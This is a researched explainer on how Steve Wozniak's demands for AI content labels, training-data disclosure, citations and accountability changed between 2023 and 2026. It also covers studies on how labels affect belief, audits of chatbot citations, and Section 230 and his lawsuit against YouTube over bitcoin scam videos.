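# Steve Wozniak on labeling AI content, publisher accountability and regulation

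## What has Wozniak asked for, and how have his demands changed?

Steve Wozniak is an American engineer who founded Apple with Steve Jobs in 1976. He designed its first two computers, the Apple I and the Apple II, and worked there until 1985, according to Rogelberg (2026), in *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak admits he’s ‘disappointed a lot’ by AI*. Since 2023 he has spoken often about generative AI, meaning systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images, sound or video on request. In a BBC interview in May 2023, he asked for clear labels on AI-generated material, accountability for the people who publish it, and regulation of the large technology companies. He is sceptical of AI and said "I don't use AI much at all" in an interview that Rogelberg quoted in March 2026.

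Over three years, Wozniak has shifted the emphasis of his demands from the publisher towards the AI provider. Suppose someone has a chatbot write a false news story, turns it into a narrated video and posts it on YouTube. That person is the publisher because they chose to put it before the public, YouTube is the platform because it carries what its users post, and the company that makes the chatbot is the AI provider. One company can fill more than one role (Google owns YouTube and also makes the Gemini models), and a newspaper that publishes an AI-written article on its own site doesn't need a platform. US law gives "publisher" a narrower and disputed meaning, but the everyday sense fits Wozniak's remarks.

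### May 2023, in his words and in reporters' words

Wozniak spoke to Zoe Kleinman, the BBC's technology editor, on 8 May 2023 (Taylor, 2023, *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak says a human needs to be held responsible*). The fullest printed account is *Steve Wozniak* (2023), a version of the BBC story in the Kenyan newspaper The Star. The technology news site TechInformed reported on the radio broadcast and includes some lines that The Star lacks.

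Wozniak started with fraud, saying that AI was open to "bad players, the ones that want to trick you about who they are". Programs such as ChatGPT write text that "sounds so intelligent", and TechInformed explained why this helps swindlers. People have long recognised phishing emails, which imitate a trusted sender to collect passwords, by their bad spelling and odd grammar, but language models make few such mistakes.

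Wozniak's call for labels in this interview is available only in paraphrase. The Star reports that he "said AI content should be clearly labelled", without quoting him directly. Techzine's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak issues a warning about AI* puts "should be clearly labelled" in quotation marks, but the words match the BBC story's own prose, so Techzine was probably quoting the BBC, not Wozniak.

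On responsibility, Wozniak said, "A human really has to take the responsibility for what is generated by AI." That could mean an engineer at the AI provider, an executive at the platform or the person who posts the material. The narrower claim, that responsibility rests with "those who publish it", is the BBC reporter's paraphrase. The Hill's *Steve Wozniak calls for AI content to be labeled, regulated* (2023) repeats the claim but adds no independent support, because it is based on the BBC interview. Kleinman had the whole conversation to go on, so there is no particular reason to think the BBC misread him, but the evidence that he meant publishers specifically is a paraphrase, not a quotation.

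TechInformed reports that Wozniak wanted a label on anything published that AI had created. It adds, as The Star does not, that he held that "global media had a responsibility for ensuring that this happened". This too is the reporter's wording. It is unclear whether "global media" meant news organisations, social networks or both. The difference matters because social networks don't choose their users' posts the way a newspaper chooses each article it prints.

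Wozniak is quoted as saying that big technology firms "feel they can kind of get away with anything". The Star reports that he wanted regulation to hold them to account, but does not specify for what. In Taylor's account, they would answer for what their AI tools can do, which would make the AI provider the target. The quoted words could apply equally to platforms.

Wozniak sounded doubtful when Kleinman asked whether regulators would get it right this time, after the mistakes made at the birth of the internet. In a longer version of his reply, published by TechInformed, he compared the forces that drive for money with "the forces that drive for caring about us, for love". He said the forces that drive for money "usually win out", which he called "sort of sad". Taylor took this as a prediction that regulators, even if they stepped in, would be unlikely to take the right steps. That goes further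 than the quoted remarks, in which Wozniak described what tends to prevail without criticizing any regulator. TechInformed took him to imply that the big companies themselves held the real power to regulate AI. Wozniak also said "we can't stop the technology", and put some of his hope in teaching people to spot fraud.

A better source for Wozniak's unedited words, six days older, is the transcript CNN (2023) published of his 2 May appearance on a morning television programme. It is a rush transcript and garbled in places. One sentence condemns "those that Protestants, digital revolution", where Pringle (2023), in *Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak isn’t scared of A.I*, has "those that brought us this digital revolution". But the transcript is clear enough on labels. "We should be told, here is something that was generated by A.I.," Wozniak said. So the demand is his own, however the BBC phrased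 it, although he again did not say who should tell people.

Wozniak gave the BBC and CNN different reasons for wanting labels. He told the BBC he was worried about impersonation. On CNN, he said he wanted to know what a machine had written because he prefers "things that are always right" to things that are "a little bit unpredictable and flaky". A label can warn readers that an article may be unreliable, and an honest newspaper could print one beside an honest article. Labels do much less against impersonation, because swindlers are the publishers least likely to use them. Wozniak came close to conceding this on CNN when he said "you cannot regulate bad people very well."

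Wozniak thought regulation could restrain companies. He described it as telling producers, "you will obey, you will not do certain bad things." He compared it to the Bill of Rights, the first ten amendments to the US Constitution, which among other things forbid Congress to pass certain kinds of law. Regulation on this model would prohibit specific acts and allow everything else, and he insisted that it would not stop anyone from doing business. Pringle summed this up as a "guardrail", a word that people have since associated with Wozniak but that does not occur in the CNN transcript. Asked whether such regulation could be global, Wozniak answered that "there never can be".

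In the May 2023 CNN interview, Wozniak also said that AI could be a good reporter but that "there should always be a human editor". He complained that when a user reports something illegal on YouTube or Twitter, the company removes it and another instance appears, "like, Whack a Mole". He was speaking partly from experience, since he had been suing YouTube over scam videos that used his image. His complaint implies that platforms share responsibility with the people who post the material. He was therefore asking something of both publishers and platforms, but he did not say how their duties fit together.

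In the same week, Wozniak described a different kind of remedy to Bloomberg, in remarks that Pringle quotes. He suggested that if the builders of the internet had given it protocols (the shared technical rules by which computers exchange data) under which "you can always identify anybody", spam would be "almost impossible". TechInformed reports the same idea from the BBC broadcast. Verifying senders' identities arguably addresses his main fear more directly than labeling AI content, because it would expose an impostor whether a person or a machine wrote the message, while a label describes only how the message was made. It would also have ended internet users' anonymity, an objection he does not address in the remarks Pringle quotes. He presented the idea as a missed opportunity from which AI designers might learn, and did not ask anyone to rebuild the internet.

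### What he signed in March 2023

Before any of these interviews, Wozniak signed *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology. The signatories asked AI laboratories for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Kahn (2023) reported on the letter on 29 March.

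Two items in the letter's list of what developers and policymakers should build together relate to Wozniak's later demands. One is "provenance and watermarking systems", intended "to help distinguish real from synthetic and to track model leaks". Provenance here means a record of where a file came from and how people have edited it, and a watermark is a signal inside the AI output that software can detect and people usually cannot. Neither is a label in Wozniak's sense. A reader learns that a picture is watermarked only after a program checks it and somebody passes on the result. The second purpose, tracking leaks, is to trace a model that has escaped its maker's control, not to inform readers.

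The other item is "liability for AI-caused harm", and the signatories did not say who should be liable. They may have been thinking mainly of AI providers, since the rest of the letter addresses laboratories, but a rule holding publishers or platforms liable would fit the wording equally well. The wording therefore doesn't show what Wozniak meant by "a human" six weeks later.

How much of the letter was Wozniak's own view is uncertain. He told Bloomberg that he had signed more because of who else was signing than because of anything he had read: "The people I trust were going in this direction." By the time of the BBC interview, he was saying that nobody could stop the technology, which seems at odds with a call to pause it. Pringle's quotations from Bloomberg make the two positions slightly easier to reconcile. Wozniak wished there were a chance to think about AI before it arrived, admitted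 "we don't really have that chance", and wanted to be on the side of responsibility regardless. His signature looks like general support for caution rather than considered agreement with each clause.

### From labels to sources

In March 2025, at the Talent Arena event in Barcelona, Wozniak asked for more than a label. Capacity Media's *Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak pushes for AI transparency* quotes him as saying that "we must know whether the information comes from technology", and he also wanted to know how the AI's makers had trained it and what sources it had used. He had made the first demand before. The new ones apply to the AI provider, because a newspaper or a YouTube user who works with a commercial chatbot generally does not know what went into its training. He also argued for more open-source software, whose code anyone may inspect, so that people could "go back, review the technology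 created, and perhaps improve it".

He made much the same case in San Francisco at Navigate, a conference held by the cloud-computing company Civo. The Stack's report is undated, so it is unclear whether he spoke there before or after Barcelona. "You should be told which AI, how is it trained?" he said, and he wanted AI answers to come with "citations like scientific journal articles" that users could click. His example was the lawyers who had relied on court precedents supplied by a chatbot and discovered in court that the cases did not exist. A link to each judgment would have let them check the cases, whereas a label would not have helped because they already knew they were using AI.

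By 2026 Wozniak's demand had become very exacting. Government Technology's *Steve Wozniak Calls for AI Regulation at Lehigh University Event* reports that, in a talk at the Pennsylvania university, he said each sentence of a chatbot's answer should link to the exact source of its information. The article paraphrases this demand rather than quoting him.

Training-data disclosure and citation are easy to confuse, and Wozniak tends to treat them as one request, but an AI provider could meet either demand without meeting the other. Training-data disclosure is a public statement of what a provider's system learned from. It might list millions of documents without showing a reader which of them a given sentence is based on. A citation points to a document where the reader can check one claim. That document need not have been in the training data, since many chatbots now search the web before they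 answer.

Wozniak's interest in training data is partly about fairness to the people who made it. At the Civo conference he objected to AI companies that take material without crediting or paying its creators, saying "there's a reason that patents and trademarks are in our Constitution". (The clause he seems to have had in mind protects authors and inventors but does not mention trademarks.) At Lehigh he went further and doubted that technology companies would offer the transparency he wanted, because of the "illegality" in how they had trained their models. Only that one word is a direct quotation. In 2023 he had expected money to defeat the regulators, without explaining how. His Lehigh remark suggests a more specific obstacle, since an honest list of sources could serve as evidence against the companies in court. If he is right about their motive, they will not disclose their sources voluntarily,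 and the case for a legal duty is stronger.

Wozniak has repeatedly compared AI to a reporter who needs a human editor. "AI is like a reporter," he told the Lehigh audience, "and the human being has to be the editor." He had said almost the same on CNN in May 2023, but his idea of who the editor is has changed. On CNN he was answering a question about political advertising, and the editor stood between the machine and the public, as a publisher does. In *Technology legend Steve Wozniak surveys the IT landscape*, an interview published by the Swiss investment firm Pictet Asset Management, he says "you should be the editor", referring to someone who uses AI to write a paper and must choose its meaning and expression for themselves. He now expects everyone who asks a chatbot a question to check the answer, not only publishers. This also explains why citations have come to matter so much to him,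 since an editor needs sources to check against.

### A reversal or a narrowing?

In a 2026 interview with Pictet, Wozniak made the remark that looks most like a change of mind. He said that people say AI needs regulation, "but how can we regulate something we can't really define?" Read alone, this contradicts what he told the BBC. A law has to identify what it covers, so a general law on AI has no clear subject if nobody can say what AI is.

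Wozniak also says, "The regulation we need is to know what it was trained on," and shortly afterwards, "We need citations." He complains that AI companies claim to be transparent but are open only about prices and new versions.

Wozniak's position seems mostly consistent. His trouble is with defining intelligence. Earlier in the interview he accepts the word "artificial" but rejects "intelligence", because nobody understands how brains store memories or what an idea is. The drafters of a disclosure rule have to decide which products it covers, and firms will argue about borderline cases, but the drafters don't have to decide whether a machine thinks. The European Union and California had already passed laws on training data in 2024 that use working definitions of this sort. His objection therefore has some force against a general promise to "regulate AI" but little against the particular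 rule he proposes.

Wozniak still favored government action. In the same interview, he expects self-driving cars to need new laws and suggests that pressure on companies over pollution might have to come from government. His reason, which is close to his earlier remark about money, is that a technology company has a boss, "and that boss is the shareholder". The Lehigh report, from the same year, paraphrases him as calling outright for stricter regulation of AI.

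For the chatbots that people already use, Wozniak's demands have narrowed from a broad wish to hold big firms to account to a request that AI providers supply two kinds of information. Labels have become less prominent in his demands, but he has never withdrawn his call for them. The Pictet interview and the report from Lehigh don't mention labels, but neither is a complete record of his opinions, and in Barcelona he effectively asked for labels when he said he wanted to know "whether the information comes from technology".

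Wozniak has moved the other way on AI that does not yet exist. Engadget's *Steve Wozniak, Prince Harry and 800 others want a ban on AI* reported that in October 2025 he joined more than 800 public figures in calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that would far exceed human abilities. The ban would last until there is "broad scientific consensus" that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. This is the most sweeping restriction he has endorsed. It has no six-month limit like that of the 2023 letter, and it depends on a term at least as hard to define as "AI". His signature therefore suggests that he does not firmly hold that governments cannot regulate what they cannot define. But as with the 2023 letter, signing somebody else's text is weaker evidence of his thinking than an answer in an interview.

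No statement by Wozniak on labels, responsibility or regulation has been found from the second half of 2026. As of 17 September, the newest entry in 9to5Mac's *Steve Wozniak Archives*, a running list of the site's stories about him, covered the opening of a Wozniak merchandise shop, and the one before it covered the superintelligence ban. The list omits his AI remarks from earlier in 2026, so he may well have made later ones that drew little notice. For now, the Pictet and Lehigh versions are the latest known form of his demands.

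## Would labels and citations help people judge what they read and see?

Wozniak first wanted people to know when a machine had made something, which a label can tell them. He later wanted them to be able to check where the machine got its facts, which they can do with a citation. Both labels and citations can fail before they reach the reader.

### How a post gets its label

To label a social media post, a platform needs some signal that AI made the picture or video. The simplest signal is a declaration, which the uploader makes by ticking a box. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026), an audit of four platforms, reports that Instagram, TikTok and YouTube require a declaration for realistic AI material (Instagram exempts still images), while X makes it optional. Declarations do little when makers don't want to disclose their use of AI, and even among honest makers,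 a missing declaration doesn't prove that the work was made without it. Spotify, which displays AI credits that artists volunteer, admits that "the absence of a credit doesn't mean AI wasn't used", according to Music Business Worldwide's *YouTube will now automatically detect and label AI videos*.

The other two signals come from the AI provider's software and don't depend on the user's honesty. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) explains that under C2PA, the main standard for provenance metadata, the AI tool writes its own name and the file's editing history into a record and signs it cryptographically. Software can then check that nobody has altered the record. But the record is stored alongside the picture and is easily lost when people copy or re-share the file. A watermark is in the pixels, so it tends to survive copying better,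 but a platform needs the right detector to find it. Some AI tools add neither signal.

Next, the platform has to read the signal. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) lists nine platforms that say they look for such signals, including Facebook, LinkedIn and TikTok. A platform may look for only some signals, and it may also delete them. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts, the platforms had removed most of the original signals, although Google's and OpenAI's checking tools could still recognise their own. If someone re-posts such a file elsewhere, the next platform has fewer signals to detect.

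Finally, the platform has to show the label where people will see it. Instagram and YouTube put some of their labels only in the post's description, one or two taps away. Among the audit's 10,722 posts, 60% of Instagram's AI labels and 82% of YouTube's were visible on the post itself.

If a file arrives with no signal, the platform can only guess from its content whether AI was used. YouTube introduced a detection system for this in May 2026. Even professionals find it hard. *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026) examined 112 articles by the British fact-checkers Full Fact, all on false material with a suspected AI element, and only 33 stated without qualification that AI was involved. Wrong guesses hurt people whose own work is mislabeled as AI, and *Governance of AI-Generated Content* found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, with an appeal procedure for them. YouTube lets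 creators overrule a label that rests on its new detector alone, which helps those who were mislabeled but also lets dishonest creators remove correct labels.

### Swindlers don't label their work

Someone who clones a celebrity's face to sell a fake investment will not label the post as AI-made. In a hypothetical feed of 1,000 posts, 300 are AI-made, and 20 of those are scams. If the honest makers of the other 280 label 90% of them and the scammers label none, 252 AI-made posts carry a label, but all 20 scams go unlabeled.

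| | All posts | Labeled | Unlabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by people | 700 | 0 | 700 |
| Made with AI, honest | 280 | 252 | 28 |
| Made with AI, scams | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Total | 1,000 | 252 | 748 |

A missing label is decent evidence that a person made the post, since AI made only 48 of the 748 unlabeled posts (6.4%), compared with 30% of the whole feed. But all 20 scams are unlabeled, so they make up 2.7% of the unlabeled posts, compared with 2.0% of the whole feed. If the honest makers labeled all their AI posts, the scams' share of unlabeled posts would rise to 2.8%.

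That is a small increase, and a reader who ignored the labels would be no worse off than before. The harm comes from a natural inference. A reader may notice, correctly, that unlabeled posts are mostly human-made, and go on to trust them more, when those are the posts that contain every scam. (Scams made without AI, which the example leaves out, would be there too.)

The usual reply is that labeling shouldn't depend on the people who make the content. If AI providers mark everything their systems produce, and platforms label whatever carries a mark, it matters less whether swindlers disclose their use of AI. The system could miss many scams and still help. In the invented feed, automatic labels on six of the 20 scams would cut scams' share of the unlabeled posts to 1.9%, slightly below where it started, and labels on 12 would cut it to 1.1%. But swindlers can choose their tools, and will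 prefer those that leave no mark. Labels also don't take scams out of circulation. YouTube doesn't demote labeled videos in its recommendations or stop them earning money, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos* (2026).

A second reply is to help honest sources prove their material is authentic. C2PA can show that a picture is a real photograph as well as that it is synthetic, and a swindler would find it much harder to forge a news agency's cryptographic signature than to leave off an AI label. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) give some evidence that honest publishers need this help. They showed 2,870 British adults the same news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image, and varied whether a credit or label appeared. Many participants thought the real photograph was fake. Those who thought an image was AI-made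 were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter, even when the photograph was real, and their opinion of the outlet fell by a similar amount. Participants also had trouble remembering where the picture came from, so a discreet credit line may not be enough.

### How often do platforms label AI posts?

Much of the first reply depends on whether platforms act on the marks in uploaded files. On 21 September 2026, Rijsbosch and colleagues used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street, and posted them on four platforms. Fifteen of the files carried a signal that free checking tools could detect. A day later, the platforms had labeled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Instagram labeled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8.

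Earlier results were worse. Indicator, an online publication that investigates digital deception, uploaded 516 AI posts to five platforms in 2025 and found labels on 169. When it repeated the test in March 2026, LinkedIn and Pinterest labeled 67%, YouTube about half, and Instagram only 15 of 105 images. Instagram seems to have improved a great deal between March and September, though the two audits used different tools and the September one was small. Progress has also been uneven. In March, YouTube labeled everything that came from OpenAI's models, according to IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, but in September it missed the one OpenAI video in the test.

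Test uploads make platforms' labeling look better than it is, because researchers don't try to hide anything. To see what happens to real posts, Rijsbosch and colleagues searched for words such as "flood", "war" and "trump" in late August and had experts examine a sample of the results. Among 400 such posts, the experts found 43 deepfakes, realistic synthetic scenes that a viewer could take for genuine. Only 14 (33%) carried a platform's AI label, and creators may have added some of those labels themselves. The true rate could be lower, since the experts counted only fakes they could recognise. If platforms labeled a third of the scams in the invented feed, they would label about seven of the 20, and unlabeled posts would be barely safer than the feed as a whole.

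Political campaigns have strong reasons to mislead, but unlike anonymous swindlers, they can be identified. The Wesleyan Media Project, a university group that tracks political advertising, counted 220 campaign videos made at least partly with AI in the run-up to the 2026 US midterm elections, as of 11 October. More than 70% did not disclose the use of AI, according to *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Some used AI for something harmless, such as a stock shot of a handshake, but an advertisement for Ken Paxton, a Senate candidate in Texas, showed a synthetic version of his opponent delivering a made-up monologue on God and gender.

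The share of AI advertisements with a disclaimer fell as their number grew. As of May, 48% of the first 33 had one, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion*, which also notes that many states don't require disclaimers. The October figure may overstate disclosure, because the project finds AI advertisements partly by searching for disclaimers, as its *Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican* (2026) explains, and is therefore more likely to miss those without one.

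### What a label does to belief

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested several versions of a label on 7,579 Americans. Each participant saw one social media post, with or without a label, containing an AI image that journalists or fact-checkers had already found misleading. Labels reduced belief in the post's claim by 0.21 standard deviations in the first experiment and 0.25 in the second. This is a noticeable but modest effect, which would put the average person who saw a label at roughly the 40th percentile of belief among those who saw none.

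A plain "AI-Generated" label lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, and a "Manipulated" label lowered it by 0.27. Taken together, the labels made people slightly less willing to share the post (by 0.15 and 0.11), but those that mentioned only AI had little effect on what people said they would do with it. In 2023, Wozniak called for this weaker kind of label, a notice of how something was made.

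Every image in those experiments was misleading, so any loss of belief counted as a success. Höltervennhoff and colleagues instead showed 1,354 people in the EU and the United States 24 posts covering all four combinations of real or AI-made image and true or false claim. One group saw no labels, one saw correct labels, and one saw labels that were wrong on a third of the posts.

Labels made participants slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images. They correctly rejected these claims 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. But participants in the labeled groups were also less likely to believe true claims illustrated with AI images, and more likely to believe false claims that came with real photographs. They seem to have taken the label as a judgment of whether the claim was true, although it described only the image. This mistake would make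 people more likely to believe a false caption about where a flood happened if the photograph was real.

The experimenters also computed a standard measure of discrimination, d′, which compares how often people accept true claims with how often they accept false ones:

d′ = z(share of true claims accepted) − z(share of false claims accepted)

Here z converts each share to a position on the bell curve, and a score of zero means a person can't tell the two kinds apart. The average score was 0.47 without labels and 0.41 with them. That difference only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.046), so it is weak evidence that labels make people worse judges overall, but better evidence that labels don't help much.

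*The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that unlabeled posts gain trust they haven't earned, as the invented feed suggests they might. In two survey experiments with 11,044 participants, people rated unlabeled content as more authentic when only some AI images carried labels. According to a review of earlier work in *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026), fact-checkers' warnings have a similar side effect, which persists even after researchers explain to participants how the warnings work. A notice that "not all AI content carries a label" may therefore help less than expected.

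Labels may not change how persuasive written arguments are. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, gave 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a little-discussed policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing about its author. The messages moved opinion by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. The AI label made a difference of 0.11 points compared with no label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96). Participants had noticed the label, since about 95% of those who saw it believed it.

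This result counts against labels less than it seems to, because the researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors, and a sound argument ought to persuade people no matter who wrote it. Calling the model an "expert" may also have offset some distrust. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025), which used a representative sample of British adults, found that an AI label made people rate a text as less accurate. Still, content can influence people who know it is artificial. Clark and Lewandowsky report in *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings* that deepfakes still influence viewers who have been warned, and Travis Ridout, who co-directs the Wesleyan project, expects AI advertisements to influence even voters who recognise them.

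### What a citation adds

*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* says that a label "does not supply evidence about the artifact; it supplies a category". Someone who sees "AI-generated" above a paragraph about a drug's side effects knows to be careful, but not which sentence to doubt. If each sentence linked to its source, they could check whether the source mentions the side effect. Wozniak had this kind of help in mind for the lawyers who cited invented court cases.

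Chatbots with web search now supply links most of the time. *Sources of Truth* (2026) collected 1,140 answers to questions about mental health and found that 7.3% cited nothing. The share was highest for ChatGPT, at 14.5%, compared with 7.1% for Google's AI Overview and 0.3% for Perplexity, an AI search engine.

A link is useful only if the linked page supports the statement it is attached to. *DeepTRACE* (2025), a method for auditing AI research tools, measures both citation accuracy and citation thoroughness. Accuracy is the share of an answer's citations whose source supports the cited statement. Thoroughness is the number of accurate citations divided by the number of cases in which one of the answer's sources supports one of its statements, whether or not the answer cites it there. In the paper's example, four of an answer's seven citations are accurate, so its accuracy is 4/7, or 57%.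 There are ten cases in which a source supports a statement, so its thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%.

In practice, the sources that AI answers cite often don't fully support them. *Verified Misguidance* (2026), which surveys earlier audits, cites a finding that up to 90% of language models' answers to medical questions lacked full support in their sources. A single unsupported statement puts an answer in that group, so the figure doesn't mean that 90% of the advice was wrong, but readers still can't assume that the links back up what an answer says. The survey lists invented references as a separate problem, and notes that a correct answer can cite a source it didn't come from.

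A chatbot that cites sources more often is not necessarily more accurate. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on questions about the news. Google's Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, yet 93.7% of its answers were accurate. OpenAI's GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was accurate in 85.0%. Across all six models, the correlation between citation rate and accuracy was weak (0.31) and not statistically significant, but six models are too few to rule out a real relationship. Both companies have since released newer models. Missing links may still help readers judge accuracy in some cases. Hindi had the lowest citation rate of the languages and regions tested, and its answers were also less accurate, probably because the chatbots' searches found too little information.

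A rule that required only links would therefore be easy to satisfy and might make poor answers look better researched. Wozniak's sentence-by-sentence version is much closer to what DeepTRACE measures, but it is more work for the reader. In *Synthetic Sources?* (2026), an audit of 2,848 answers from four AI search engines, answers with in-text citations had nine on average. A lawyer about to file a brief will open all nine, but someone with a casual question probably won't.

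That audit tests whether the cited pages are AI-generated. If they are, a reader who follows a link finds more AI-generated text, and a label on that page would be useful after all. However, citations can do little about the fraud that worried Wozniak in 2023, because a scammer who pastes a chatbot's answer into an email can leave them out.

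## Who can be held responsible for AI material that is published?

Labels and citations depend on people being willing to use them. Wozniak's other demand, that somebody should answer for AI material, matters most when people won't use them. The BBC's phrase "those who publish it" could cover the person who posts, the news outlet, the platform or the AI provider. The person who posts a scam is usually the guiltiest and the hardest to find. Victims therefore tend to sue the platform, but in the United States a 1996 law usually blocks these suits.

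### Section 230

Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, no provider or user of an online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provided. The victim of a libellous letter can sue both the writer and the newspaper that prints it, but only the writer if the letter appears as a Facebook post. Congress wanted to protect free exchange online and to encourage websites to remove offensive material without fearing that this would make them liable for whatever they missed.

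Courts treat decisions to publish, withdraw, postpone or alter material as a publisher's work. Leaving a fraudulent video up is therefore a publishing decision, and Section 230 protects the platform for that reason. If Wozniak meant that platforms should be legally responsible as publishers, he was asking for the kind of claim that the law rules out.

Section 230's protection covers only other people's material. A platform is responsible for anything it creates itself, and for users' material if it contributes to what makes that material illegal. Section 230 also does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law.

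### Wozniak's lawsuit

Wozniak had tested these limits before he spoke to the BBC. The California Court of Appeal's *Wozniak v. YouTube* (2024) describes a scam in which criminals took over popular YouTube channels, renamed them after technology celebrities or companies, and deleted the old videos. They then played footage of Wozniak, Bill Gates or Elon Musk speaking at a conference, with text promising to double any bitcoin that viewers sent. Viewers who sent bitcoin got nothing back. The scam had used Wozniak's name and image since at least May 2020, and the criminals also hijacked his own channel.

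Wozniak and 17 victims sued YouTube and Google on 21 July 2020. They alleged that YouTube knew about the scam, recommended the videos to people interested in cryptocurrency and sold the scammers targeted advertising. YouTube replied with a demurrer, an argument that a complaint fails in law even if everything it alleges is true. The trial judge expressed sympathy for the victims but accepted the argument and dismissed the case in 2022, before any court had tested the allegations against evidence.

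On 15 March 2024 the appeal court agreed that Section 230 barred most of the claims.

| What the plaintiffs said YouTube did | Why the court held the claim barred |
|---|---|
| Failed to protect channels from hijackers | The claim depended on the scam videos that followed |
| Designed misleading features, such as view counts that scammers could inflate | This claim, too, depended on the scam videos |
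| Failed to warn users | The warning would have been about other people's videos |
| Sold advertisements and recommended the videos | The scammers wrote the advertisements, and the algorithm treated their videos like any others |
| Broke promises about security and personal data | The promises were general policies, not specific commitments |

The court contrasted the case with one against Snap, the company behind Snapchat. Parents alleged that a filter that recorded their sons' speed had encouraged them to drive at over 100 miles an hour before a fatal crash. That claim could proceed because the danger came from the filter and didn't depend on anything a user had posted. In the hijacking case, by contrast, nobody would have lost any bitcoin if the hijackers had left the channels' content alone, as Goldman (2024) points out in *Section 230 Applies to Claims Over Hijacked Accounts (Except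 Maybe Verified Accounts)*.

But a loss can have more than one cause, and the hijackers needed both YouTube's weak security and their own videos. Under the court's reasoning, a platform has little legal incentive to fix a weakness that harms people only through what criminals post.

### The verification badge

One claim, about YouTube's verification badges, had a different outcome. YouTube puts these badges on some channels to show viewers that the owners are who they claim to be. The plaintiffs alleged that YouTube had left badges on channels it knew criminals had hijacked, and had given a badge to at least one channel while that channel was broadcasting the scam.

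The court first considered who had created the information in the badge. On the facts alleged, YouTube alone had created it, so Section 230 did not protect it as somebody else's speech. The court distinguished an earlier case about eBay, whose seller ratings only passed on information from customers and dealers.

The plaintiffs also had to show that the badges contributed materially to the illegality, but their complaint was weak on this point. Only seven of the 17 victims said they had relied on a badge. The plaintiffs did not make clear whether YouTube had issued the badges before or after the hijackings, or which legal claims depended on them. They also did not explain how a badge made the use of Wozniak's image without his consent any more illegal. As pleaded, the surviving theory therefore supported the defrauded viewers' claims more than Wozniak's own claim over his image.

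The plaintiffs could not easily fill some of these gaps without YouTube's records, which would show when it issued each badge and what it knew at the time, but the trial court had barred them from demanding evidence. Their lawyer, Brian Danitz, wanted permission to investigate how YouTube creates badges, according to Bloomberg Law's *Steve Wozniak Case Cues Test of Internet Liability Shield Limit* (2024). Filling the gap about reliance did not require those records, because victims know whether a badge persuaded them. The appeal court allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite the badge claims, expressed no opinion on whether they would succeed, and left the trial court to reconsider the bar on evidence.

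Both sides found support in the ruling. Danitz told Spoto (2024), in *Wozniak's Success in YouTube Case May Cue Blue Check Liability*, that it showed Section 230 "is not a get out of jail free card". Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, called it a strong endorsement of Section 230 and thought the plaintiffs were "a long way from winning". They are describing different parts of the decision, but Goldman's view is the better guide to its immediate effect, because the plaintiffs had lost nearly every argument and still had to prove that the badges mattered. Felix Wu, a law professor at Cardozo, told Spoto that they would probably struggle to do so.

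The court refused a rehearing in April 2024. CBS News' *Steve Wozniak on fighting internet scams*, an undated report probably from 2025, describes the suit as "tied up in court now for five years". There is no known later ruling or settlement, so the badge question appears to remain open.

Google told CBS that it takes abuse seriously and acts "quickly when we detect violations", and that users can report impersonators. Wozniak's wife, Janet, said she had reported the video several times and YouTube had done nothing. In the statement as CBS quotes it, Google does not address her account or the allegation about badges.

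CBS also interviewed Jennifer Marion, who was not one of the 17 victims in the 2024 ruling. She sent the scammers 0.9 bitcoin, then worth $59,000, and said she had been watching "a video from a verified business". Her loss implies a bitcoin price of about $65,000, a level first reached in 2021, so people were still falling for the scam well after Wozniak sued. The complaint lacked testimony like hers for ten of its victims.

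### A label that misled

An AI label might not have applied to the videos in Wozniak's case. The scammers used real footage of him talking about bitcoin and put a false offer around it. An accurate notice about how they made the videos could have said that the footage was genuine, which might have helped the fraud.

Scammers now use AI for the same trick. *Fake Trump Bitcoin Giveaway Streams Are Everywhere* (Puri, 2026) reports that a fake livestream of Donald Trump promised to double viewers' cryptocurrency during the Super Bowl and drew an estimated 200,000 viewers, though Wozniak's complaint alleged that scammers inflate such numbers with bots. An AI label would be accurate on that video, but a rule that covered only AI would miss the same scam when it uses real footage.

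The badge was itself a label, and it marked a channel that criminals controlled as trustworthy. Account theft is also a problem for Wozniak's idea of an internet on which "you can always identify anybody", because a criminal who steals a verified account takes over its reputation. A system of verified identities therefore needs a way to detect thefts quickly.

The court's reasoning may also matter for AI labels. If a platform merely displays an uploader's statement that a video is AI-made, the label resembles eBay's ratings, which came from users. If the platform's own detector produces the label, it looks more like YouTube's badge. The platform could then face a claim over a wrong label, although the injured person would still have to show that the label contributed to something illegal. This risk might lead platforms to label more carefully or to label less.

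### Is the immunity "totally absolute"?

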